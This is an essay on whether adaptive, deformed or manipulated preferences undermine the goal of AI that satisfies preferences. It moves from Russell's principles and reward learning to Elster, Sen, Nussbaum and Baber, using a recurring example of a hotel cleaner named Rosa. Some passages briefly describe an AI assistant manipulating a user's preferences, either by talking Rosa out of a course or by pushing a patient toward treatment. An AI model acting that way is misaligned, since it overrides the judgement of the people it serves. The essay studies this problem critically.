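# Adaptive, deformed and manipulated preferences as objections to preference-satisfying AI

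## What does it mean for an AI to satisfy preferences, and which preferences cause trouble?

An AI satisfies a person's preference when it brings about what the person prefers. Much research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, aims to build systems that find out what people prefer and then bring about as much of it as they can. This goal comes from economics and moral philosophy, where preferentism is the view that a person's good consists in having their preferences satisfied. In AI, the word also refers to the view that AI systems should aim to satisfy preferences.

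Preferentism faces an objection about where preferences come from. People who have gone without something for years may stop wanting it. Others want what harms them because they grew up under injustice or because somebody manipulated them. Satisfying such preferences seems a poor way to benefit people. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum made these cases well known in debates on welfare, and the philosopher Iason Gabriel later applied Sen's version to AI.

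Suppose Rosa cleans rooms in a hotel, and her AI assistant has several times mentioned a free training course that could lead to a better job. She tells the assistant to stop mentioning it, and it stops. Her instruction alone does not settle whether the assistant served her well.

### What a preference is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to somebody, unlike the claim that X is better than Y. It is comparative because it ranks one thing against another, which merely liking something does not do. In practice, it matters which two things are compared. Rosa's instruction shows that she prefers silence about the course to more reminders, but not whether she prefers skipping the course to taking it. An assistant that treats these as one preference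 is inferring the second from the first.

A preference is satisfied when the state of affairs that the person prefers occurs. The person need not feel pleased, or feel anything (Fumagalli 2025, *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*). If a father prefers that his daughter do well abroad, and she does, his preference is satisfied even if he never hears about it. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, separates satisfaction from feeling because people want actual money, success, love and respect, and would not accept an illusion of them that felt exactly the same. So an assistant built to leave Rosa pleased after every conversation has a different aim from one built to bring about what she prefers, even if the two mostly recommend the same replies.

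Economists usually also assume that preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the person either ranks one higher or ranks them equal. Transitivity means that a person who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that, given these and a few further axioms, a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, can represent the whole ranking. A person who obeys the axioms chooses as if maximizing the expected value of that number. Utility in this sense only represents preferences and implies nothing about pleasure.

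### Revealed, stated and informed preferences

Researchers distinguish preferences by how they identify them. A revealed preference is one they infer from a choice. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice, without reference to mental states. On the simplest rule, X is at least as good as Y for a person who picks X from a set of options that also contains Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample in which a visitor stays at a friend's house for tea when the alternative is going home, but hurries home when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Judged by these choices alone, the visitor ranks tea above home and home above tea. But the visitor's taste for tea hasn't changed; the second offer revealed something about the friend.

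A stated preference is what a person says they prefer. Asking has a clear advantage because people can rank things they will never get to choose between, such as which prize to win in a lottery. But people don't always act on the preferences they state. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, connects this with what psychologists call the attitude-behaviour gap, and points out that people's surroundings, or a trade-off against something else they value, may keep them from acting on what they care about. Rosa's instruction is a stated preference. If she had only swiped the reminders away, the assistant would have had a revealed preference instead.

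An informed preference is what a person would prefer with full information and sound reasoning. Harsanyi's example is Ron, who has severe pneumonia. Medicine A is the best treatment, but Ron believes it is B, which would do almost nothing against his type of pneumonia. Ron's actual preference is for B, but his informed preference is for A, because he would choose A if he knew the medical facts. Harsanyi thinks welfare economics and ethics should use informed preferences. He lets the person decide what these are, not outsiders, so a drug addict's informed preference is whatever the addict concludes after careful reflection on the facts, whether that is to quit or to carry on. He excludes "spurious" preferences, such as a compulsion to wash one's hands all day or a taste that people talk themselves into because it is fashionable.

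Fumagalli would class Harsanyi's high standard as "ideal". Fumagalli uses "informed" only for preferences that rest on accurate information and considered judgement but don't require perfect knowledge or unlimited powers of thought. Nobody can directly observe preferences under either standard, and Harsanyi himself calls informed preferences theoretical constructs. This is a serious limitation for an AI system, which has to work from what people do and say.

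### From choices to a reward function

Developers collect people's choices (such as what they clicked on or bought), ratings, and comparisons, in which a person reads two chatbot answers and marks the better one. They use this data to fit a reward function, a rule that gives higher numerical scores to the outcomes a person prefers. Economists call this a utility function.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded behaviour and searches for a reward function under which that behaviour would make sense. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's comparisons between answers, fit a reward function to them, and then train the chatbot to give answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation trains the chatbot on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward function, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues,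 2024) observes that it still assumes a reward function lies behind them. Many recommender systems rely on a cruder assumption, that users find most rewarding whatever they are most likely to engage with.

People make mistakes, so these methods treat choices as noisy. The usual model is Boltzmann rationality, which takes the probability of a choice c to be

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here E[U(c)] is the expected utility of making the choice, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit the person always takes the best option. To learn a reward, developers run the formula backwards, from choices to utilities. Suppose that before her instruction Rosa had dismissed nine reminders out of ten. With β set to 1, the formula scores silence about the course about 2.2 points (the natural logarithm of 9) higher than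 a reminder. With β set to 0.5 the gap doubles to 4.4, and developers cannot tell from her dismissals which setting is right. The score also doesn't show why she dismissed the reminders.

The model also assumes that people choose consistently, apart from the noise, but Li cites a study of two decision experiments in which about half the participants chose in ways that did not fit standard models of rational preference. That is a reason to treat any single fitted number with care, though the method can still produce a rough score that is useful in a narrow task.

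### Russell's three principles

The clearest definition of a beneficial AI in terms of preference satisfaction comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. Russell starts from what he calls the standard model, in which people write down an objective and the machine pursues it. This works for chess. It fails in the wider world because people can seldom write their objectives down completely and correctly, and a capable machine will pursue a faulty objective as hard as a good one. He proposes three principles instead, which he also sets out in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*:

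1. The machine has a single objective, which is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the outset the machine is unsure what those preferences are.
3. What it learns about them comes, in the end, from human behaviour.

Behaviour here includes speech, so Rosa's instruction counts.

Russell and his collaborators formalise this idea as an assistance game, in which a human and a robot play together and the robot's job is to maximise the human's payoff. In the basic version, only the human knows the payoff function. The robot starts with a probability distribution over the payoff functions the human might have, and updates it as the human acts. The human, knowing this, may act partly to teach the robot.

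The robot gains by asking, waiting and deferring because it is uncertain about the human's preferences and can still get evidence about them. If no further evidence could arrive, it could average over the possibilities and act on the average as though it were certain. Its uncertainty also removes any incentive to stop the human from switching it off, since the human reaching for the switch is evidence that the robot was about to do something unwelcome.

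Russell's principles do not amount to "do as the user says". Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, reads Russell as concerned with preferences over complete future lives. On that reading, Rosa's instruction about reminders is one piece of evidence about how she wants her life to go, and an assistant that follows Russell might reasonably ask her about it. Russell also names a problem that his principles leave open. Human preferences change, and researchers would have to make sure an AI has no incentive to change them into ones that are easier to satisfy.

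Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take the word "preferentist" from the philosophy of welfare and use it for a wider cluster of ideas. Besides the aim of satisfying one person's preferences as fully as possible, the cluster includes doing so for many people's combined preferences, modelling human behaviour as roughly utility-maximising, and treating utility maximisation as the standard of rationality. They introduce the label to argue against these ideas.

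### Evidence, constitution, authority

Writers give three reasons why satisfying preferences should be the goal. They often conflate these reasons because all three lead to the same action in ordinary cases.

One answer is that preferences are evidence of a person's good, which may be something other than preference satisfaction, such as health or enjoyment. A preference can therefore be misleading. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, hold that preferences reliably indicate what is good for people who are concerned with their own interests and judge those interests reasonably well. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, doubts that this is enough to guide policy. He sets out three conditions for choices to be evidence of well-being: the person has true beliefs about the options, can evaluate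 what serves their well-being, and is aiming at it. Someone who does not know that a drink contains arsenic fails the first condition. Someone mildly hungry who gives a sandwich to a starving stranger meets the first two but is not aiming at their own well-being.

A stronger answer is that a person's good consists in having their preferences satisfied. Fumagalli defends this for informed preferences. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, denies it even for preferences that are informed and rational. Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, illustrates a problem for the claim with a choice between saving 10,000 acres of rain forest and an important boost to one's career. A person can sincerely prefer to save the forest, but it would be strange to conclude that its survival makes them better off than the career boost would. Defenders therefore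 have to exclude some preferences, and it is hard to find a principled way to decide which.

The remaining answer is that preferences have authority because it is the person's life, so others should go along with them whether or not the result is good for her. Sobel's own proposal, the "autonomy principle", is of this kind. It lets the informed person decide which of her concerns should count when others take her into account. Valdman (2007), in *Respecting Persons, Respecting Preferences*, argues that respect for citizens as persons gives the state some obligation to help satisfy their preferences, but only the autonomous ones. What autonomy requires is disputed. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, separates sovereignty, which is having the last word on a matter, from non-alienation, which is living by one's own deep commitments. If someone else made a decision for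 a weak-willed person, she might live closer to her commitments but would lose sovereignty over that decision.

De Vita's *Individual preferences and social justice* quotes Harsanyi's "principle of preference autonomy", which makes a person's own wants and preferences the ultimate criterion of what is good for that person. The name suggests authority, but the principle is about the person's good, so the two are easy to confuse.

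The difference can be large for an AI. Wright imagines a patient who refuses a treatment out of fear of the pain, despite knowing that the treatment would serve their overall good. Wright fears that a preference-satisfying AI would decide that the patient "really" wants the treatment and force or manipulate them into it. Wright grants that such an AI could count the patient's dislike of manipulation as a further preference, but objects that the AI would then be weighing the refusal alongside other preferences when it ought to respect the refusal first. Russell's wording of his first principle fits any of the three answers, so it does not settle this dispute.

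### Four histories of one refusal

Rosa's instruction to stop mentioning the course could have come about in at least four ways, and later sections return to all of them.

- She thought the course over and is not interested.
- She wants the course, but her employer would punish her for taking it, and the reminders are painful. This is constrained choice: she picks the best option available while still preferring one that is out of reach or too costly.
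- She used to want training of this kind, and years of refusals ended the wish. This is an adaptive preference, one that changed because her options were limited. Where injustice did the limiting, philosophers also speak of a deformed preference.
- An assistant whose training rewarded it for pleasing her talked her out of the course. This is a manipulated preference, the product of another agent's influence that bypassed her own judgement.

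If each of these women dismissed nine out of ten reminders, the formula above would give each the same 2.2 points in favour of silence.

The Rosa who thought it over causes no trouble, since all three answers imply that the assistant should drop the subject. The Rosa with the vindictive employer doesn't refute preferentism either, because she still prefers the course. An assistant that concludes otherwise has misread her, and better questions could correct the mistake. The Rosa who gave up is a harder case, because she may have no hidden wish left to find. If her good consists in satisfying the preferences she now has, the assistant serves her well by keeping quiet, and the years of refusals don't matter. The evidence claim at least leaves room to call her present preference a bad guide to her good. The Rosa whom an assistant talked out of the course did have the final say, but the assistant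 shaped her decision, and by keeping quiet it now satisfies a preference that it created.

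## How did such preferences become an objection in welfare economics?

Welfare economists compare policies by how well off each would leave people, so they need a measure of well-being. Through much of the twentieth century, the usual measure was preference satisfaction. People who want little because they have little can score well on it, and around 1980 a few philosophers and economists argued against the measure for this reason.

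### Why economists trusted preferences

Part of the attraction was practical, since economists can observe people's choices but not their feelings. John Hicks, a British economist who came to accept Samuelson's idea of revealed preference, described studying people "only as entities having certain patterns of market behaviour" and did not claim to see inside their heads. Some economists also doubted that anyone could show one person's wants to be better than another's. Milton Friedman thought "men can ultimately only fight" over differences of value. If he was right, economists have no standing to correct what people want and can only help them get it.

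Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), collects these views to argue against them, but she also finds a moral motive behind them. People who define welfare by preferences want to respect others' choices, avoid imposing alien values on them and count everyone's desires equally. She calls the plainest version "subjective welfarism", on which all existing preferences count equally and society should choose by combining them. Few economists accept it without exceptions, and most would at least correct for factual mistakes. Christopher Bliss strongly defends the view as a way to measure living standards in poor countries, but he allows that an expert may know better than the inhabitants how unhealthy they are. Harsanyi's informed preferences also correct for careless reasoning.

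Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, uses "welfarism" for any view on which the value of a state of affairs depends only on people's utilities. Utilitarianism is the version that adds the utilities up. Utility may mean pleasure or fulfilled desire, and Sen criticises both interpretations. In an address published in The New York Review of Books, he said that much social policy rests, openly or tacitly, on a utilitarian calculus of pleasure and desire.

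### Elster's fox

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster based his objection on the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and so declares them sour. He published it first in an essay, *Sour Grapes – Utilitarianism and the Genesis of Wants* (1982), and expanded it in a book, *Sour Grapes* (1983). He asks why "individual want satisfaction" should be the criterion of justice when people tend to fit their wants to their possibilities. A utilitarian would see no loss of welfare in keeping the fox away from the grapes, because the fox thinks them sour. But he thinks so because he is convinced that he will never have them, so anyone who cited his preference to defend the exclusion would be citing an effect of the exclusion.

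Suppose an economist scores the fox by the share of his wants that he fulfils. If he wants ten things and gets all of them except the grapes, he scores 90 per cent. If he then stops wanting grapes, he has all nine things he wants and scores 100 per cent, though nobody has given him anything.

Elster aims the objection at every variety of utilitarianism, whether it judges single acts or general rules, looks at total or average utility, and measures how strongly people want things or only the order in which they rank them. All these versions start from people's wants, and the fox's wants are already a product of his situation.

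Elster objects only to some changes in what people want. Nussbaum sets out the distinctions he draws, and the hotel cleaner Rosa, who no longer wants to hear about a training course, can illustrate them.

- Learning. Rosa takes the first class and finds the work dull. Elster thinks that changes based on experience are likely to be irreversible. Adaptive preferences reverse easily, as with someone who prefers the city while living there and the country after moving to it.
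- Precommitment. Rosa wants to stay near her family, so she turns down the course in advance to avoid temptation. She has narrowed her own options on purpose, to suit a preference she already had.
- Character planning. Rosa decides that ambition makes her miserable and trains herself out of it, as a Stoic might.
- Wishful thinking. Rosa still wants a better job but persuades herself that her present one will lead to it. Her view of the situation has changed and her desire has not.
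- Manipulation. Somebody else deliberately works on her until she loses interest.

An adaptive preference, in Elster's sense, results instead from a causal process that the person neither controls nor notices. He contrasts it with an autonomous preference, which the person has reflected on and has chosen or at least endorsed. The fox of the fable is an awkward example because he seems to have acquired a false belief about the grapes, which a single taste would correct. A fox who knows that the grapes are sweet but has stopped wanting them is a harder case for a theory of informed preferences, because he makes no mistake of fact.

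Elster also offers a practical test. If a person wants to do something and is free both to do it and not to do it, then necessity cannot have shaped the want. But failing the test does not show that necessity did shape it. If Rosa has no access to the course, her preference not to take it fails the test, even if she thought the matter over and would have declined anyway. And as long as her employer keeps the course out of reach, an observer cannot see whether her preference would reverse if she had access.

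Nussbaum thinks Elster's account of adaptive preferences covers too many cases. Children who want to fly like birds drop the wish, and are probably better off for it. She herself gave up wanting to be the best opera singer in the world, and a short man gives up the idea of playing professional basketball. Like the fox with the grapes, these people failed to get something and stopped wanting it without deliberate effort, yet few of us would urge them to keep wanting it. Elster's own main examples come from political history: feudalism kept people from aspiring to equality and material comfort, and the industrial revolution released their discontent. Nussbaum thinks those people were right to keep wanting what they could not yet have, because human beings have a right to those things. She concludes that Elster needs a theory of what people are entitled to, and that an account of how preferences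 form cannot supply it.

### Sen and the trimmed desire

Sen began with poverty, and his objection to utility measures did not at first depend on adaptation. His 1979 Tanner lecture, *Equality of What?*, compares two people with the same resources, one of whom has a disability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) explains, the disabled person can do less with those resources because she has to spend much of her money on a wheelchair to get around. A utilitarian might propose giving her more until the two are equally happy. But if she gets great pleasure from very little and the other person is hard to please, the utilitarian would have to give the extra money to the other person.

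Adaptation makes this more than a freak case, because deprivation itself can make people easy to please. Sen writes that deprived people may have got used to inequality, may not know that society could change, may have lost hope of relief, or may accept the established order as legitimate. It then makes sense for them to enjoy small mercies and limit their desires to what seems possible, since this protects them from serious disappointment. Sen therefore need not call them irrational. La Fontaine ends his version of the fable, which Elster prints at the head of his chapter, by asking whether the starving fox did not do better than complain. Sen could agree that it did and still object to an economist who treats the fox's contentment as evidence that it has eaten.

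Nussbaum points out that his cases differ from Elster's in two ways. They include people who never had the desire, because they grew up without the good or heard from childhood that it was not for people like them. They also all concern basic goods such as food and health, so they exclude examples like the disappointed basketball player.

Sen also responds to scholars who doubted that the idea of personal welfare applied in some traditional societies. They had observed that a typical rural Indian woman, if asked about her own welfare, would find the question unintelligible or answer by describing how her family was doing. Sen replies that such perceptions vary within a society, and that political movements and paid work outside the home can change them quickly. He adds that unequal arrangements often last by "making allies out of the deprived", so a lack of protest is poor evidence of equality.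 Illness and undernourishment also harm people whether or not they are inclined to discuss them.

Sen thinks such perceptions can also make the deprivation worse. He describes the household as a place where people both cooperate and compete. They gain from living together, but they must divide food, medical care and work. The division depends partly on how each person sees their own interests. Other things being equal, Sen suggests, someone who attaches less value to her own well-being will get a worse deal. If a woman asks for little because she has always had little, she may continue to get little as a result, and her family could respect everyone's expressed wishes and still leave her underfed.

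Sen uses survival as evidence of deprivation that does not rely on complaints. When he wrote, Europe and North America had about 106 women for every 100 men, while the less developed countries as a whole had 97. He calculated that India would have had about 30 million more women, and China about 38 million more, if they had matched Africa's average ratio of women to men. These figures don't measure what the women wanted, but they show the scale of the harm that a measure based on contentment might miss.

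Sen's best-known evidence of adaptation, which Nussbaum reports, is a survey of widows and widowers that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out near Calcutta in 1944, a year after famine struck Bengal. Of the widowers, 45.6 per cent ranked their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows. None of the widows chose "indifferent", which Sen notes is the more subjective of the two words. Yet widows in India tend to be especially badly off in health and nutrition. Sen infers that "quiet acceptance of deprivation and bad fate" reduces how much dissatisfaction people express, and that a utilitarian calculation then uses the distorted figure as if it were accurate.

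The widowers were about eighteen times as likely as the widows to call their health poor, and it is hard to believe that the widows were that much healthier. Still, the inference that the widows were in worse health rests on what is generally known about Indian widows. In Nussbaum's account, nobody compared the answers with a medical examination of the same people. The survey also can't distinguish a widow who regarded her condition as normal from one who did not want to complain to an official. Sen himself gives an example of how far a survey from those years could mislead. After the famine, an investigator asked people at food relief centres which of their relatives had died, and found an excess of male deaths. The people at the centres were disproportionately women, who typically had more men than women in their immediate families, so Sen thinks the method biased the count.

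A larger problem with using the survey against preference satisfaction is that the investigators asked the widows about their health, not their preferences. A widow who called her health good might still have gladly seen a free doctor. The survey is therefore strong evidence against measuring welfare by asking people how they are, but it counts against preference satisfaction only if the widows had also stopped wanting better health. Some critics reply that deprived people often want more and are merely settling for less.

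### Nussbaum's conversations in India

Nussbaum adds cases in which people's views changed over time. Vasanti, a woman she talked with, put up for years with a husband who beat her. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also something that women who depend on men have to bear. She eventually left him, and by the time of Nussbaum's book she was helping other battered women report their cases to the police. Another woman, Jayamma, worked at a brick kiln, where women did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. At home, her husband spent his earnings on himself while she supported the children and did all the housework. She didn't protest either arrangement because she thought that was just how things were.

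Nussbaum describes women in the desert area around Mahabubnagar, in Andhra Pradesh, who were severely malnourished and whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this, and did not think of themselves as malnourished or of their surroundings as unhealthy. Their discontent grew after a government consciousness-raising programme encouraged them to question their situation. They began asking the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They also began keeping flies off their food and washing more often. When Nussbaum asked what had changed most, they answered together, "We are cleaner now." She reports that they would not choose to return to their old way of life.

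The programme at first made the women worse off if only preference satisfaction counts, because it gave them new wants that the local government had not yet met. Nussbaum regards it as progress, and most people would probably agree. That judgement must rest on something other than how well the women's preferences were satisfied at the time.

This evidence is also limited because Nussbaum met the women after the programme, so the account of their earlier contentment is retrospective. The programme also seems to have given them information as well as new aspirations. Women who did not know they were malnourished lacked a medical fact, and Bliss or Harsanyi would correct that without giving up preferentism. On this reading, the women had always preferred health and learned what it required.

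Nussbaum answers that more than information is usually missing. She distinguishes two steps in how the women changed: they came to see that their situation was bad, and they came to see themselves as citizens with a right to a better one. Jayamma had taken neither step about her wages, whereas Vasanti always knew that the violence was bad but did not think of it as a violation of her rights. Learning that one has a right is not quite like learning a medical fact, because it is hard to describe what one has learned without taking a position on what people deserve.

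Nussbaum makes the same point with a group of self-employed women in Ahmedabad who belonged to an organisation called SEWA. They made videos showing poor women doing unfamiliar work, such as health care, and viewers gained the confidence to try such work themselves. A defender of preferences could say the videos helped viewers discover what they truly wanted. But videos can also teach women to hide at home all day or to believe they were made for abuse, and she doubts that any purely formal rule could approve of one kind of teaching and reject the other. People call the SEWA videos an improvement because they already value self-respect and economic independence.

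Economists sympathetic to preferences had noticed the same pattern. In his 1992 Nobel address, Gary Becker observed that low expectations among employers and teachers can lead members of minorities to underinvest in their education and training, which then makes them less productive. Becker's example resembles the version of Rosa who gave up on the course. Nussbaum notes that such a choice can be described in two ways. A woman who wants little schooling may have a distorted preference about schooling, or she may have a sound preference for a good life and a mistaken idea of how to get one. The philosopher John Stuart Mill had described something similar a century earlier in *The Subjection of Women*, where he argued that men wanted willing obedience from women and used women's whole education to produce it.

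### The argument in numbered steps

The three writers share enough for one argument to cover most of what they say.

1. If a person's good consists in satisfied preferences, then two people whose preferences are equally satisfied are equally well off, whatever the history of those preferences. Elster, Sen and Nussbaum all take this to follow from the view they oppose.
2. People sometimes adjust their preferences to the options they have, without intending to. Elster describes the mechanism. Sen and Nussbaum provide cases, and extend the claim to people who never formed the wish at all.
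3. A person who lacks food, health or safety may therefore have preferences as well satisfied as those of somebody who has all of these. Sen presses this step hardest, and Nussbaum's village near Mahabubnagar is an example.
4. The person who lacks them is nevertheless worse off. Sen and Nussbaum both defend this.
5. So a person's good does not consist in satisfied preferences. Sen and Nussbaum both draw this conclusion.

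Elster does not need the fourth step. His version needs only the principle that a preference cannot justify denying people something if the denial produced the preference. He concludes that satisfying wants cannot be the criterion of justice and social choice, and he can leave open whether the fox is any worse off. The two versions challenge different reasons for satisfying preferences. Sen and Nussbaum attack the idea that preferences constitute a person's good, and they give examples in which preferences are also bad evidence of it. Elster attacks the authority of preferences, at least when they have adapted to the available options.

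The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applies a version of Elster's point to law. People tend to value an object more when they already own it than when they have the option to buy it, which psychologists call the endowment effect. As Nussbaum describes Sunstein's argument, legal rules determine who initially owns what, so they help to create the preferences that people report. A government that justifies its laws by those preferences is relying partly on the effects of its own laws. Nussbaum thinks this is especially serious for basic institutions, which welfarists like Harsanyi hoped to derive from preferences.

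A preferentist can resist the argument in several ways. One is to reject the second step by denying that deprived people have changed what they want. Another is to revise the first step by counting only informed preferences, so that some histories do matter. Nussbaum replies that the more demanding versions of this second response rely implicitly on a theory of value. Harsanyi, for example, requires a state of mind that suits rational choice. Nussbaum asks whether Vasanti, who was afraid of her husband and of how she would survive without him, was in such a state. If she wasn't, because a person must be free from fear and aware of her own worth, then Harsanyi is far from taking people's wants as he finds them.

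The fourth step matters most, and the writers give the least independent argument for it. A committed preferentist can say that a contented person who lacks good food isn't badly off at all. Sen, whom Nussbaum quotes, replies that being unable to get the nourishment one needs is important in itself, not because the person is dissatisfied. He is appealing to a judgement about cases. Readers have to decide whether they are more confident that the underfed villager is badly off or that welfare is preference satisfaction, and most find the first easier to believe. That seems to me a respectable way to argue, though it will not persuade a determined opponent.

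The argument also does not show that preferences count for nothing. Nussbaum uses "platonism" for the opposite extreme, the view that what people want is irrelevant to what is good for them, and she rejects it too. She thinks it would be disdainful to improve nutrition in the village without caring what the women there thought of the change.

### Capabilities instead of preferences

Sen proposed looking at what people are able to do and be. A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as voting or being well nourished or educated. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates "real" with voting. A woman may have the legal right to vote but live 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station with no transport. Another may live next door to one but face violence if she goes in. Neither has the capability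 to vote. A woman who could easily vote and stays at home has the capability but not the functioning.

This is also why counting money or goods is not enough. What a person can do with them depends on her body, her surroundings and the rules of her society, which writers in this tradition call conversion factors. The disabled person in Sen's lectures has the same income as her neighbour but fewer capabilities, because that income buys her less mobility.

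Measuring capabilities also avoids the problem with the fox, because what the fox is able to eat doesn't change when it stops wanting the grapes. By this measure, the widows near Calcutta would have counted as badly off if they could not get food or treatment, however they rated their health.

Economists could have reached that result by measuring functionings directly, but Sen and Nussbaum both have a reason not to stop there. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Nussbaum (2001) says that making capability rather than actual functioning the political goal partly avoids the problem of paternalism. A government that aims at capability makes sure people can get enough to eat but leaves them free to fast. Whether an AI system could do the same is a separate question, since it would have to work out which opportunities a particular person really has.

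The capability approach still needs a way to decide which capabilities matter. People can have the capability to pollute a river or to choose between two identical brands of washing powder, but few people think a government should guarantee these. Sen and Nussbaum disagree about how to decide. Sen treats the approach as a general framework for comparing how people are doing. He refuses to fix a list, and thinks capabilities should be selected and weighed for a given purpose through public reasoning, meaning open discussion among the people concerned.

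Nussbaum wants principles that a country could write into its constitution as guarantees for every citizen, and she thinks these require a definite list. Its ten entries are life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason, which includes planning one's own life; affiliation with others; relations with other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. She defends the list with an independent philosophical argument, and uses as secondary support the fact that people who are informed and unafraid tend to want what is on it.

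If the people taking part in the public reasoning Sen favors have already adapted their desires to their circumstances, they may leave out exactly what they have learned to do without. A fixed list of capabilities protects them from that, but it invites the complaint, which Nussbaum takes seriously, that philosophers have no business telling real women what is good for them. She answers that tradition and intimidation can weaken people's desire for liberty too, so a politics that never questions existing desires may serve democracy badly. She also suspects that Sen has a list in practice, because the cases he worries about always involve hunger, illness or illiteracy, and never people who were unable to have a career in basketball.

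Sen and Nussbaum would reach much the same verdict on the Rosa whose employers refused her for years until she stopped wanting to train. If she still could not take the course, both would say that she lacks a valuable opportunity and that her indifference does not make up for it. If the course is truly open to her, both would let her turn it down.

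## Do deprived people want less, or settle for less?

The argument against preferentism depends on deprivation changing what people want. But many deprived people may only be making constrained choices. A woman who takes a bad job may want a good one as much as anybody and know that she won't get it. If so, preferentists can easily explain why she is badly off, since she isn't getting what she prefers.

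### Baber and the least-worst option

The philosopher H. E. Baber thinks that most of the famous cases are of this kind. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) begins by separating preference from desire. On Baber's reading, critics such as Nussbaum think of a desire as a felt craving that hurts when it goes unmet. Baber uses "preference" to mean a disposition to choose something if informed about the options. A person can have such a preference without feeling anything about the option now, or even knowing that she has the preference. For example, a student who signs up for Spanish because she has never heard of Sanskrit may prefer Sanskrit.

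On this definition, the fox never stopped preferring the grapes. He stopped craving them, but he would have jumped for them if they had come within reach. Baber writes out the fox's preference ranking and those of two women in Nussbaum's book: Jayamma, the brick-kiln worker, and Vasanti, who stayed for years with a violent husband.

| | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
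| The fox | Grapes, no frustration | No grapes, no frustration | No grapes, frustration |
| Jayamma | Better job, no frustration | Present job, no frustration | Present job, frustration |
| Vasanti | A home, no beatings | A home, occasional beatings | No home, no beatings |

Each of them took the second option, believing the first was out of reach. Baber calls this choosing the "least-worst" option and considers it rational. Jayamma looked at how life went for other women in her position, concluded hers would go the same way, and avoided getting angry about it.

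Rankings also remove the oddity that the fox's score rose when he gave up on the grapes. If the economist uses the fox's ranking instead of counting his fulfilled wants, losing the craving moves him from his third choice to his second, and only getting the grapes would move him to his first. Baber uses this to explain why improving one's life is better than adjusting to it. Baber is a dieter who no longer craves bread and cheese and walks past the cheese counter out of habit, but would go back to cheese at once if a treatment made it harmless. Losing the craving was a gain, but getting the cheese as well would be a bigger one.

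Almost any situation is better than some other, so almost any situation satisfies some preference. Baber therefore treats preferentism as a theory of which of two situations is better for a person, not of whether she is doing well. A woman who prefers an abusive marriage to sleeping in the street is better off in the marriage, but she is still badly off. The third step of the argument against preferentism was that a deprived person's preferences may be as well satisfied as a comfortable person's. Baber denies that this is true of women like her, and says preferentists should give them more options.

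Baber's evidence is what the women did when their options improved. Vasanti left her husband when her own family took her back, which she had no reason to expect given the custom. The women near Mahabubnagar asked for clean water once they thought asking might work. Baber finds it hard to imagine that, before the government programme, they would have told an interviewer that they enjoyed malnutrition and wanted no electricity.

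Baber contrasts deprived people with the bank employees whom robbers held hostage in Stockholm in 1973. One hostage, Kristin Ehnmark, phoned the prime minister from the vault and begged him to let her leave with the kidnappers. Years later she said that such an experience changes a person's values. Because the hostages did not readily take the chance to escape, Baber accepts that their preferences had really changed, but thinks such changes are rare, including among the deprived. The contrast suggests that we can test whether a person wants less or is settling for less by making a better option available, ensuring she believes it is real, and seeing whether she takes it.

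Surveys about domestic violence seem to be stronger evidence against Baber's view. In 19 countries, a third or more of women agreed that a husband can be justified in beating his wife, and in Rwanda 96 per cent did. Baber suspects that many respondents were reporting their community's rules rather than their own opinions, since people who have never met another moral code may not separate the two. The answers have also changed quickly. Between 2003 and 2013, the share of women in Nigeria who accepted wife-beating fell from 44 to 21 per cent, and over a similar period the share in Benin fell from 39 to 10 per cent. Secondary education and household wealth were the most consistent predictors of rejecting it. This fits Baber's view that the women lacked information about how other people live, but it fits equally well with the view that their values changed, because schooling can both inform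 people and change their values.

### Narayan's bargainers

Baber's women put up with something they dislike because the alternative is worse. The philosopher Uma Narayan describes women whose position is more mixed. In *Minds of Their Own* (2002), she criticises two figures that Western feminists tend to imagine when they think about women elsewhere. The "prisoner of patriarchy" obeys only because others force her. The "dupe of patriarchy" has absorbed her culture's values so completely that she imposes its rules on herself.

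Narayan finds neither figure among the Pirzada women, who wear the burqua. They complain that it makes them faint in hot weather, that they can't see properly and trip into drains, and that it makes them look like water buffaloes. They know that seclusion has limited their schooling, and call themselves "frogs in a well". But many would feel uncomfortable in public without the burqua, which is part of who they are, and they care about their reputation and the approval of their elders. Some also find it useful, because they can throw it on over old housework clothes when going out in a hurry, or slip off to the cinema and pass their husbands in the street unrecognised.

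Narayan says that such a woman chooses a "bundle of elements", some of which she wants and some of which she doesn't, and lacks the power to choose only the ones she wants. Narayan also calls this "bargaining with patriarchy". The phrase comes from Kandiyoti's *Bargaining with Patriarchy*, which compares systems of male dominance and argues that each sets different rules that women learn to work within. In the sub-Saharan African pattern, for example, polygyny makes wives insecure but leaves them areas of relative autonomy.

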